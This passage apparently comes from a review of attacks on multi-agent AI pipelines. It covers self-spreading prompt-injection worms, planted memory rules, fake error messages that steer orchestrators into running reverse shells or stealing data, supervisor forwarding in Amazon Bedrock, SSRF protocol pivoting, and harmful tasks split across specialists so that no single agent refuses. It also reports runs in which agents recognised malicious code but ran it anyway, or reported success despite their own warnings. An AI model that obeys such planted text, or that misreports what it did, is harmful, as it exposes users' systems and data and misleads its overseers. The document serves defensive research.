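The ratio of 3.91 is less dramatic than it looks. The attacked agents count in both sums, so the ratio can't fall below 1, and it depends heavily on how many agents the attacker targets. If an attack changed four agents equally, the ratio would be 4 with one target and 1.33 with three, even though the total damage was the same. Two runs of a language model can also differ in wording without any attack, which may add to the total.

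For a single specialist, lowering a risk rating worked in 88% of attacks, while raising a stock price worked in 44% and redirecting a transfer in 42%. Later agents used the rating as evidence for their own judgements, so the attacker needed to change only that one value.

Rahman and colleagues also found that a guard model cut the success rate of shared-context attacks from 71% to 5% by comparing each specialist's answer with that specialist's record of tool calls. However, the guard also reduced the share of harmless requests that the system handled correctly from 97% to 67%.

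### Worms in agent frameworks

Tests in 2026 moved from purpose-built simulations to agent software that people use. OpenClaw, the target of *AgentWorm*, had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. At the start of each session it loads a set of files into the agent's system prompt, including its operating rules. The attack uses this in three phases:

1. A message from an infected agent persuades the victim to add the attacker's text to its own rules file.
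2. When the victim restarts, it reads the text as part of its system prompt and carries it out.
3. The added rules also tell the victim to pass the text on whenever it replies or acts in a shared channel.

The text begins as a stranger's message, with the lowest rank, and returns as the agent's own standing instructions, with the highest.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five models on an unmodified version of the program. All three phases succeeded in 63% of trials overall, from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. The attack worked in 82% of trials that used malicious skill files, 55% of those that sent instructions directly and 51% of those that used web pages. On some models, the planted text spread more often than it ran. On Kimi-K2.5, it ran in 48% of trials and spread in 55%, so an agent that blocked the harmful command could still pass the text to other agents.

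How easily a method infected one agent did not predict how far the planted text would travel. On Minimax-M2.5, directly sent instructions succeeded in 96% of single-victim trials, more than either of the other two methods. But they survived least well in chains of up to five hops, because each agent had to write them out again.

The researchers infected the first agent themselves and ran all the agents on one machine, with no human conversation around them. They expect real-world spread to be slower. Newer versions of several of the tested models have since appeared.

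*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports similar spread in isolated tests of three frameworks. One message from an unprivileged account infected a chain of three agents within each framework, and also a chain that crossed between frameworks. Nobody had to act after the first message, because the agents wake up on a schedule and reread their stored files. The tests show that these chains are possible, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed in a typical installation.

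Commercial coding agents also carry planted content through several steps. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) traced it through files, memory and tasks given to subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, before the agent took a harmful action while still doing the user's task. The researchers found such multi-step attacks for 502 of 837 planned combinations on Claude Code and 757 of 1,016 on Codex. They warn that these counts are not success rates, because the number of attempts varied.

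### How topology changes reach

In a chain, planted content has to pass through every agent before the target, and any of them can drop it. In a group chat, it can reach the target in one hop, so it hardly matters whether it would survive several retellings. In a hub, the target is never many hops away, but all content goes through the orchestrator, which can block it for everyone or send it to any agent.

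*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested several ways planted content can travel between agents. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts, and cascades through the orchestrator succeeded in 28%. Successful cascades did the most damage because one compromised agent made the whole system fail.

When agents choose their own contacts, planted content has no fixed path to follow, and its spread depends on how many contacts the agents make. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. All 10 agents in the smallest town were infected by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in the largest by about turn 10.7, so a town five times as large took little more than twice as long. The infection spread quickly at first, when infected agents mostly met healthy ones, and slowed when few healthy ones remained.

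Zhang and colleagues use a standard model of epidemics to project growth on a network. If each infected agent contacts k others per cycle, each contact succeeds with probability p, and operators clean a share γ of infected agents per cycle, an outbreak keeps growing in its early stage when

(1 + kp)(1 − γ) > 1

If each contact has a 63% chance of infecting another agent and half of all infected agents are cleaned each cycle, one contact per infected agent per cycle multiplies the number of infected agents by 0.82, and the outbreak dies out. With two contacts, the factor is 1.13 and the outbreak continues. The researchers also project the spread to 40,000 agents, using equations rather than a test and assuming that all agents are equally connected and equally vulnerable.

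The number of hops only partly measures how far planted content spreads, because its reach also depends on how the agents are connected. For example, two hops without being flagged, the threshold Bappy and colleagues use, could cover half of a long chain or every agent around a hub.

### Content that outlives its source

Even if the forum's moderators delete the malicious post the next day, its content stays in the orchestrator's notes. Yang and colleagues distinguish messages, whose influence may end with the exchange, from shared state such as summaries and plans, which can influence agents again later. In all 90 trials in *AgentWorm*, the planted text was still in the rules file after five restarts, and no agent removed it.

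If a system retrieves only a few memories at a time, planted content can be stored without spreading. In the simulated towns, agents recalled three memories, chosen by relevance, recency and importance. GPT-4o, which rated importance, gave the self-copying prompt an average of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When the prompt also included an instruction to award full marks, the average rose to 10. Each retrieval then made the memory count as recent, so the system was more likely to retrieve it again.

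Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, studied stored instructions that change which tools an agent uses. They call these memory control-flow attacks, and represent the agent as

𝒜 = ⟨F, 𝒯, M, Φ_ret, Φ_upd⟩

An agent retrieves entries from its memory for a task and writes new ones. An attacker uses ordinary conversation to plant a rule in this memory, such as a preference for a risky tool. The attack counts as successful only if the agent later retrieves the rule and changes its behaviour on a harmless task. In most tests, the researchers cleared the conversation after the rule was planted and before the harmless task began, so that only the memory could explain the change.

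The tests covered GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Malicious memories made the agent choose the risky tool in 97.2 to 100% of cases and put required steps in the wrong order in 52.8 to 69.4%. Neither happened with empty or harmless memories. When users corrected the agent in words, it returned to the risky tool on later tasks in every case. When 100 harmless memories were added alongside the malicious one, the attack still succeeded in 91.7 to 100% of cases.

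When the system summarised a conversation before storing it, the malicious rule got into memory in 61 to 64% of cases, down from 97 to 100%. Every rule that got in still worked, and in these tests a shortened version was as effective as the original.

These were single agents with their own memory, so the tests don't cover the steps by which a web page's text would reach a shared store. The tests also used direct, forceful rules. But even a weaker memory can become dangerous over time. If a stored sentence has a 10% chance of affecting each later task independently, it affects at least one of the next 20 with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In a shared store, those 20 tasks may belong to different agents that never read the original page.

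## How planted content reaches a privileged action

Planted text can pass through several agents and mislead them without causing a privileged action. In the five-agent pipeline, an attacker who starts from a forum post must change the orchestrator's plan to run code or send an email, because summarizing the thread requires neither the coder nor the mail agent.

### How a false error changes the plan

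An orchestrator uses the data a worker returns to write the answer, and uses the metadata, such as error messages, to decide what to do next. For example, if a page won't load, the orchestrator may ask the coder to write a short program that fetches the page another way. Developers build orchestrators to try to work around errors because a system that stopped at the first failure would be much less useful.

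A worker's report of what happened and the text of the page it read usually reach the orchestrator in the same message. The program that fetched the page records whether it loaded, but if the worker describes the outcome in words, the orchestrator can't tell a real failure from one that someone described on the page. An attacker can therefore write a post that looks like an error message and suggests a remedy, such as running a certain file.

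A false error is more persuasive than a plain command because the remedy it proposes seems to serve the user's request. The user wants to know what the thread contains, and running the file looks like the way to find out, so no agent has to abandon its task. The remedy is still a planted instruction, but the false error makes it look reasonable.

Triedman and colleagues describe a run as an action trace, the sequence of agents' actions and the outputs that link them. In simplified notation, a hijacked run is

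A₁ → A₂ → … → Aᵢ(d′) → attack trace

where d′ is the planted document and Aᵢ is the agent that opens it. Everything before that point is normal. Afterwards the system follows a sequence of actions that the attacker chose, and under the researchers' definition it keeps doing so until the run ends.

### From the forum post to the coder

In the five-agent pipeline, the attack could proceed like this:

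| Step | What happens | Why the agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator asks the web researcher to open the thread | The user asked for a summary |
| 2 | The web researcher finds a post that imitates an access error and offers a file as the way to unlock the thread | The post looks like an ordinary obstacle |
| 3 | The web researcher reports that it is blocked and passes on the remedy | Its job includes reporting problems |
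| 4 | The orchestrator asks the coder to download the file and open it | The coder has the necessary tools |
| 5 | The file contains a second false error, which claims that the file opens only as a program | The first remedy seemed to work, so this looks like the next step |
| 6 | The coder runs the file, and the attacker's code gets the coder's permissions | The request came from the orchestrator |

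Every agent stays within its own permissions. The web researcher can't run code, and the coder becomes a confused deputy for the attacker without ever reading the forum post. The attacker could reach the mail agent the same way if the false error claimed that readers must request access by email.

### The experiments on three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested such attacks on three open-source frameworks. In AutoGen they tried three ways of choosing the next agent: Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a written record of the task; Selector, which is similar but keeps no record; and a fixed order. They ran Crew AI with its default orchestrator and MetaGPT with its Data Interpreter, which runs code in a notebook. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the Gemini models didn't work in Crew AI.

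The user's request was always harmless, such as opening a web address and describing what was there. The researchers used two wordings of the request and three styles of false error, and ran each combination ten times. Each rate for a given model and orchestrator is therefore based on about 60 runs, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. In most tests the attacker's code was a reverse shell, which lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. To count successes safely, the researchers changed the code-running agent so that it recorded the attempt and stopped.

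In the main attack, a web page directed the agents to a second file that contained the harmful code. The last two columns compare the mean of each row with the average that the paper gives:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean of the row | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% | 64% |
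| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 58% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% | 45% |

The paper's headline range of 45 to 64% comes from the averages printed in the last column, but averaging the rows gives 49 to 77%. For AutoGen, the printed averages match the results of a different test, in which the user asked about a malicious file on the local machine. The researchers probably swapped the two sets of averages rather than the individual results, because the individual results appear under the same heading in two tables. A swap would not explain MetaGPT's 45%.

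The fixed order had the highest mean. With a fixed order, the attacker doesn't have to persuade an orchestrator to call the agent that runs code. But the differences within AutoGen are small and vary by model.

The form of the attack also affected its success. These are again means of the individual results:

| System | Web page, code in a second file | Local file | Web page that includes the code | Screenshot on a web page |
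|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 67% | 58% | 22% | 30% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 70% | 64% | 22% | 27% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 77% | 58% | 19% | 36% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 58% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 49% | 2% | – | – |

Putting the code on the page with the false error made the attack much less successful, perhaps because the first agent could see what it was asked to pass on. The screenshot showed the same message as the main attack but contained no machine-readable text, so a filter that checks only a page's text would miss it. The researchers also filmed themselves reading the attack aloud, and a system that transcribed the video occasionally opened a reverse shell.

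In AutoGen, the main attack worked better than the local-file attack, even though it ends with the agents opening a similar local file. Agents that have already obeyed one false error message may be more willing to obey the next. The result is weak evidence that longer attacks work better, because the possible mix-up in the tables could also explain it.

### Comparison with ordinary injection

Three known templates for indirect prompt injection succeeded in 0 to 1% of runs. When asked directly to open a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused in 72% of cases and never opened one, while GPT-4o mini refused in 86% and opened one in 6%. The Gemini models never refused and opened one in about 40%. The difference between direct requests and planted content was largest for GPT-4o, which opened a reverse shell in 58 to 90% of runs when a web page contained a false error.

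Triedman and colleagues conclude that control-flow hijacking is a new kind of attack, distinct from indirect prompt injection. Their comparison of the two supports this only partly, because the attacks differed in more than their use of metadata. In the prompt injections, the attacker openly asked for a reverse shell, so an agent had to write the dangerous code itself, whereas the hijacking attacks used false error messages to get an agent to run a file that already contained the attacker's code. A cleaner test would have used the same file with a plain command to run it. The results do show that a model's refusal of an open request does not reliably predict whether a pipeline built on that model will carry out the same action.

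Some attacks may also have failed for reasons unrelated to security. When the researchers asked for the contents of a harmless web page, the GPT models always succeeded, but both Gemini models failed 14% of the time.

### When one agent recognised the danger

In several runs, an agent recognised the danger but the system ran the code anyway. The researchers describe these as individual cases and don't say how often they occurred.

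In one CrewAI run, the code-running agent noted that running an unknown script could be a security risk. It created a harmless substitute file and reported its contents. This did not answer the user's question, so the agent read the original file again and got the same false error. The manager then told the agent to run the script. The agent did, and the script opened the reverse shell.

An AutoGen run failed in a different way, with no agent intending to carry out the attack. The user asked about a file that contained an ordinary injection, and the coder warned against obeying it. AutoGen's executor, which runs code blocks it finds in the conversation, accurately reported that there were none and asked for one. That message prompted the file reader to give an example of the dangerous command with a comment saying not to run it, and the executor ran it.

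In other Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told it to run the code, acting on the success report in the metadata rather than the warnings in the data.

These cases suggest that one agent's refusal may not stop an attack. An orchestrator designed to work around failures can treat a refusal like any other failure and try a different agent or method. To prevent this, the system would need to stop the run when an agent reports a security concern, even if the orchestrator would otherwise continue.

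In another AutoGen run, the agents reached malicious content by accident. The user asked about a harmless file, and the agents answered correctly. They then kept taking turns, and the file reader opened the next file in the directory, which contained an attack. The system ran the attack, although the user had never asked for that file.

Automated monitoring can miss successful attacks. The researchers tried using GPT-4o mini to label the logs, but it missed too many, so they used text searches and manual checks instead. In one log, the model found neither a reverse shell nor any attempt to run one, although the attack had succeeded.

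### The attack on another framework

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so a developer can't use the rates to predict how a current system would perform. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reproduces the basic attack on Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework that the original study did not cover. It provides working demonstrations but no success rates, so it shows that the attack can work on ADK but not how often it succeeds.

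In the basic demonstration, an orchestrator sends a web agent to a malicious page, and the web agent passes the attacker's code to a code agent. ADK gives agents a tool for transferring work to each other, so the web agent can do this without the orchestrator choosing the next agent. In the five-agent pipeline, a similar feature would reduce the path between the forum post and the coder from two hops to one.

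Other demonstrations show how the attack changes when the system has memory, loops or a poorly placed check:

| Demonstration | How the attack works |
|---|---|
| Malicious tool | A tool with a reassuring name adds planted instructions to its results when it meets certain content |
| Memory | One page gets the web agent to save a false user preference about handling code, and a later page supplies the code |
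| Loop | The code agent runs code that creates a web page, and the web agent reads that page and saves the false preference |
| Web address | The planted instruction is in the part of the address after the "#" sign |

The memory attack splits the harmful content between two pages. The first contains an instruction but no code, and the second can contain just code, so a check of either page alone could miss the danger. The loop makes the attack harder to trace because the web agent gets its instruction from a page that another agent in the same system created.

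The web-address attack got past a defence that used a model to check web content. The planted text was in the address the user pasted, whereas the developer had assumed it would arrive only in a page. A copied link can carry the instruction even if the page it opens is harmless.

Trail of Bits recommends putting security checks in the software that coordinates the agents, where no agent can skip them. It also recommends limiting what agents can store. An agent that reports the weather, for example, might need to remember only whether the user prefers Fahrenheit or Celsius. If the software accepts no other value, a web page can't add a rule about running code to that agent's memory.

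### How secrets leave the system

Developers often run agents in a container, an isolated environment that limits access to the rest of the machine. This reduces the damage a reverse shell can do, but the agents may still need private data inside the container. They may also need network access, which an attacker can use to send that data out.

Triedman and colleagues tested this in Crew AI, which could draw on stored information about the user. The planted content told the system to collect personal details such as the user's email address and social security number, download a script for sending files, and send the details to the attacker. The researchers varied the models used for the orchestrator and the other agents:

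| Orchestrator | Other agents | Theft through a local file | Theft through a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 42% | 3% |

With the same worker model, a GPT-4o orchestrator always leaked data more often than a GPT-4o mini one. The researchers think this is because a stronger orchestrator is better at completing a sequence of steps. A stronger worker model reduced data theft through local files but increased it through web pages. Data theft usually succeeded less often than opening a reverse shell, probably because it required more steps.

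The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In the Azure DevOps attack, a single agent had all three. In a pipeline, they can be spread across several agents, as in the five-agent example: the file reader has the private data, the web researcher reads untrusted content and the mail agent can send data out. A developer who reviewed each agent separately might approve them all, even though the orchestrator connects them.

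One of the Trail of Bits demonstrations uses two agents to steal data. The web agent first saves a planted preference and later opens medical records. It then visits a page with unfinished code and completes the code using data from the records. The code agent doesn't need to open the records itself, because the completed code already contains the data. When the code agent runs it, the code sends the data to the attacker.

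### An attack through Amazon Bedrock's supervisor

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes attacks on the multi-agent feature of Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. It was published by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems. The attacker is a legitimate chatbot user who writes to the system directly, which is a stronger position than posting on a forum and waiting for an agent to read the post. The later stages are still relevant, because both attackers have to get instructions through a supervisor to an agent with a useful tool.

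The researchers used a public Amazon sample application for managing energy use. A supervisor directed three other agents, which handled energy forecasts, solar panels and peak demand. All four ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model. The attack had four stages:

1. The attacker finds out how the application handles requests. A supervisor may coordinate everything, or a router may send simple requests straight to one of the other agents.
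2. The attacker finds out what the other agents do. The supervisor's instructions forbid it to reveal their names, but it describes their abilities when asked in general terms.
3. The attacker writes a request that reaches the chosen agent. When it has to pass through the supervisor, the request also says not to shorten or reword it.
4. The chosen agent carries out the request.

The supervisor had a tool for sending messages to other agents, so the attacker could ask it to forward the exact text.

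Unit 42 used this method to obtain descriptions of one agent's instructions and another agent's tools. It also got the solar panel agent to create a false support ticket that asked for a refund and free credits. The tool's log recorded that the agent had created the ticket with the attacker's text. A refund would still depend on how the ticket was handled, a step that a real company could check.

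Two of Bedrock's protections were off during the tests: its guardrails, which filter inputs and outputs, and its pre-processing stage, which can check a request before the agents receive it. Turning on the built-in guardrail for prompt attacks stopped all the demonstrated attacks, though an attacker who rewrites a request until it passes would be a harder test. Amazon's security team and Unit 42 also confirmed that pre-processing could block the demonstrated attacks when developers set it up properly. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

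### Protocol pivoting

A privileged action may also be a network request. A tool server inside a company can often reach internal services that an outsider can't. If an agent can choose the address that the server contacts, an attacker who influences the agent may gain access to those services. Security researchers call this flaw server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who also publishes as Syed, includes SSRF in a broader type of attack that he calls protocol pivoting. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols and gains abilities available only through another. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes four steps:

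1. An agent that uses MCP reads a planted instruction.
2. The agent uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service.
3. The agent gives a task to another agent through Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol for delegating work. The second agent inherits the trust given to the first.
4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

The danger comes from combining systems that may each look safe on their own. An MCP server may rely on the agent to have already checked a request, while the second agent may treat any task from another agent as legitimate.

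In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (October 2026) reported on SSRF flaws that Syed had found in MCP servers. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed one. According to Syed, five US federal servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had unresolved findings.

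Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, software that connects agents to databases. According to *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the software checked some of the user's input but did not properly control redirects, which are replies that send a request on to a different address. Directly or through a planted prompt, an attacker could supply a path that led to a redirect, and the software would follow it to an internal service. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0.

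Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. It also added protection against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a permitted address during the security check and to a forbidden one when the software connects. Syed recommends checking the address when the software connects and again after every redirect, because the request can go to a different address from the one approved earlier.

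Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 (high severity) and marked real-world exploitation as unreported. The database had not yet added its own rating. Google assumed that an attacker needs neither an account nor any action by the user, and that an attack would seriously harm the affected software but no other systems. The score therefore measures the flaw in one product and is of little use for judging how dangerous a chain of agents would be.

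Infobae, a news site, reports that a flaw at the security company Rapid7 scored only 2.7 out of 10 for severity. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, reports that Rapid7 fixed it in September. Flaws reported under the same name can vary widely in severity.

Syed argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. The five fixes support this, especially JPMorgan's. One of its server's two tools for fetching content checked addresses against an approved list, but the other accepted any address. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched caller-supplied addresses, so it did not inherit the mistake. But SSRF is also common in ordinary web software, and five cases can't show how common it is in MCP servers without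 a count of the servers examined.

The evidence for the full attack is weaker than for the individual flaws. The fixes confirm that a steered agent could make certain servers send unsafe requests. They do not show that an attacker moved from MCP to A2A and then to an outside service in any of these organisations. In June, Syed described movement between protocols as an area for further analysis. His scanning tool had detected SSRF on test servers, but he made no claim about its performance on systems in use.

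Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. This fairly describes the first step, in which an agent obeys planted text. Similarly, Triedman and colleagues present control-flow hijacking as a new threat, but Trail of Bits considers it a variant of prompt injection. The newer names are still useful for describing what happens after the first agent obeys, when its request gains authority from another agent or server.

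Google's fix works whichever name is right. The server refuses a forbidden address even if every agent treats the request as legitimate, so the fix doesn't depend on a model detecting planted text. But it blocks only one kind of action. An agent under the attacker's influence can still prompt the mail agent to send a message to an allowed address.

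## Whether the weakness lies in the architecture or in the model

Google's address check works whatever model the agent runs on. Bappy and colleagues make the much broader claim that attacks succeed because pipelines lack checks between agents, and that replacing the models would leave the success rate unchanged. If they are right, a developer would gain almost nothing from a model that resists planted text better.

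### The case for the architecture

Bappy and colleagues describe three boundaries that a pipeline should enforce whenever a message passes from one agent to another:

| Boundary | What has to hold | The check they find missing |
|---|---|---|
| Content | C_data ∩ C_instr = ∅, so outside text never becomes an instruction | Cleaning text where it enters from a retrieval source |
| Delegation | The agents carry out the plan that the orchestrator committed to | Comparing the plan with what the agents did |
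| Identity | A message comes from the agent whose name it carries | Verifying credentials where the system routes messages |

They write each boundary as a function of a message and the link it travels along:

Bₖ : ℳ × ℰ → {0, 1}

ℳ is the set of messages and ℰ is the set of links between agents. A boundary has the value 1 if the message respects it and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if the web researcher passes on a command from a forum post as an instruction, the content boundary has the value 0 on the link to the orchestrator.

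The paper covers four classes of attack: injected content, impersonation of an agent, deviation from the plan and poisoned memory. To show that pipelines already fail in these ways, the researchers used 147 recorded runs from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs. They matched 452 of the 836 labelled errors (54%) to the four classes.

None of those runs had an attacker. An agent that departs from its plan by mistake shows that nothing enforces the plan, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could exploit this. The SWE-Bench recordings also come from a single agent, so they can't show failures between agents.

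To test the attacks, the researchers built a ten-agent pipeline and ran it with identical settings on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. They measured how often each attack succeeded, how much it reduced accuracy, how often the pipeline recovered and how many hops the attack travelled. Injected content travelled four to six hops before reaching any stage that could have stopped it. Attacks on the plan averaged fewer than two hops because they work by keeping agents out of the run. The pipeline rarely recovered. The highest recovery rate was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against one class of attack, and no model reached 10% against injected content or attacks on the plan.

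Bappy and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pipeline matters far more than the model. As their main evidence, they report that success rates for the same attack differed by at most 0.07 between models, while rates for the same model differed by 0.25 between attacks.

### Why the experiment can't settle the question

The researchers varied the model and the attack but not the architecture. A difference between two attacks on one pipeline doesn't show how a different pipeline would have performed. To measure the effect of architecture, they would have needed to run the same attack on at least two designs.

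The difference between attacks also depends on the success criteria, which the researchers set separately for each attack. For example, a stricter threshold for compliance with the plan would lower the success rate of attacks on the plan for every model and change the 0.25, even with the same pipeline.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It calls injected content the most effective attack, with success rates of 0.61 to 0.72, but gives higher ranges for the other attacks. The range for injected content is 0.11 wide, more than the stated maximum difference of 0.07 between models. The paper reports 1,080 attack runs, but its 20 tasks would give only 720. These conflicts make it hard to trust a comparison that depends on small differences.

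Bappy and colleagues also offer a formal argument. For a pipeline 𝒢, a model M and an attack Aₖ, they write the chance of success as

S(𝒢, M, Aₖ) = Pr[ Bₖ(m, (aᵢ, aⱼ)) = 0 ]

where the message m and the link (aᵢ, aⱼ) come from a run of 𝒢. They point out that M doesn't appear on the right-hand side and conclude that changing the model can't change S. But the models write the messages. Suppose one model copies a planted command into its report 60% of the time and another does so 5% of the time. In the same pipeline, with the same check missing, the content boundary fails 12 times as often with the first model. The formula leaves the model out of the notation without removing its effect.

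Zhang and colleagues tested a worm that succeeded more than twice as often on one model as on another in the same program, which contradicts the claim that the weakness lies entirely in the architecture.

The weaker claim that missing software checks make an attack possible is still plausible. If software reliably blocks the action an attack needs, the attack fails whatever the model does. If nothing blocks that action, the model's behaviour determines how often the attack succeeds.

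### Dividing a harmful task among specialists

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to 12 multi-agent designs. They adapted three existing tests, in which agents control a browser, write code or operate a desktop computer. The designs differed in how they divided the work, which agents could communicate and what each agent could see of the others' work.

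The attacker in this study is the user, who asks for something harmful, whereas in a planted-text attack the user's request is harmless. The results are still relevant, because a planted request that gets past the orchestrator also reaches specialists that see only part of the task.

The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed. In the mesh, agents delegate to each other without an orchestrator.

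| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

In the browser test with four specialists, one could only open pages, another could only fill in fields, and the other two could only scroll or click. A lone agent might refuse a harmful request as a whole, but each specialist received a small instruction that looked harmless. The specialists completed 95 to 98% of harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the lone agent, so a developer who tested only for performance would have chosen one of the less safe designs.

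No topology was safest everywhere. Among the three topologies with four specialists, the central orchestrator was the riskiest in the browser but the safest for code and on the desktop. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the mesh did well in the browser because each agent could see the whole goal. They think the chain's order for code, from design through coding and review to testing, made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification by the time later agents read it.

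Splitting the work sometimes helped. The lone agent completed 10% of the 100 harmful browser tasks, while an orchestrator with one executor completed 5% and refused more at the planning stage. With so few tasks, the difference in completion rates could be chance. In the code test, later agents made up for some of the orchestrator's mistakes. With two specialists, refusals at the planning stage fell from 84% to 14%, but refusals during execution rose from 3% to 36%.

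Showing agents more of each other's work did not reliably make them safer. In the mesh, full shared memory lowered the rate for code from 20.6% to 15.0%, but with a central orchestrator it raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8%.

The effect of dividing the work also depended heavily on the model. These are the browser results for all six models:

| Model | One agent | Orchestrator and two specialists |
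|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% |

The paper concludes that most multi-agent configurations are more vulnerable than a single agent. This is true for GPT-4o, whose multi-agent systems completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of 36 results. With GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the multi-agent systems completed more in 12 of 36 results, tied in 20 and completed fewer in four. In many of the ties, neither system completed any harmful tasks, so no multi-agent design could have improved on the single agent.

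The small differences are uncertain. The desktop test had only 44 harmful tasks, so GPT-5.4's fall from 11.4% with one agent to 6.8% with four specialists is a difference of two tasks. Models judged the outcomes, and the researchers disagreed with 7% of the judgements in a sample they rechecked after correcting known errors. Errors at that rate could account for a change of a few points, but probably not for a rise from 10% to 38%.

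### The same web page against one agent and seven

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tests an attacker much closer to the one-resource attacker. This attacker controls only web content, and every agent is honest. The paper compares a single agent that has every tool with a group of seven agents, keeping the user's task, the tools and the browser the same. In the group, a dispatcher assigns the task to one of five specialists, which can delegate to each other. Only a credential manager can read the user's saved passwords, and only a file handler can open files.

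Two of the attacks worked against both systems:

- **Fake login.** The user asks the system to follow a link in an email. The page imitates Amazon's login form at a different address, and the attack succeeds if the agents enter the user's real Amazon password.
- **Forum remedy.** A shop's checkout reports an error. A forum post recommends saving the session data, which can give access to the user's account, and uploading it to a checking service that the attacker owns.

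The second attack resembles the ones in which Triedman and colleagues used false errors, except that the error came from the shop and the attacker supplied only the fix. The user had also told the system to look online for known fixes and apply them, so the attacker had less persuading to do.

The researchers ran each model normally, with extra security instructions in its prompt, and with a planning step added by the framework. The table combines the three settings, with 36 runs behind each figure:

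| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, seven agents | Forum remedy, one agent | Forum remedy, seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

On average, dividing the work raised the success rate by 13 to 14 points for both attacks. But the change for an individual model ranged from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 58. A simple analysis of variance on these figures shows how much of the variation goes with the model, how much with the architecture, and how much with the particular combination of the two:

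| Source of the variation | Fake login | Forum remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 75% | 41% |
| Architecture | 5% | 11% |
| Combination of model and architecture | 20% | 48% |

These shares would change with different models or designs, and two architectures are too few for a general estimate. They are still evidence that the model matters, and they make it risky to rely on a model's score as a single agent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each resisted one of the attacks well alone but lost most of that resistance in a group.

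A likely reason is that no single agent saw everything. The credential manager received a request for Amazon credentials from another agent, and the suspicious email was no longer part of the conversation. In the forum attack, the file handler saved the session data, but when it later received a separate request to upload a file, it no longer had the context showing that the file was sensitive.

Dividing the work reduced the harm most clearly with GPT-5.2, but the reason was a malfunction. In 22 of the 26 failed forum attacks on the GPT groups, an agent wrongly decided that the system lacked a tool it needed. The same mistake would stop the group from doing legitimate work, and fixing it might make the attack more successful.

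Extra security instructions worked better on single agents than on groups of seven. They cut the forum attack's success rate to zero for three of the four single agents but for only one of the four groups. Most of the single agents often stopped before they reached the malicious post, while the groups reached it almost as often as without the instructions. The planning step did not reliably help either system. It raised the forum attack's success rate against the GPT-5.2 group from 33% to 75%, though each figure comes from only 12 runs.

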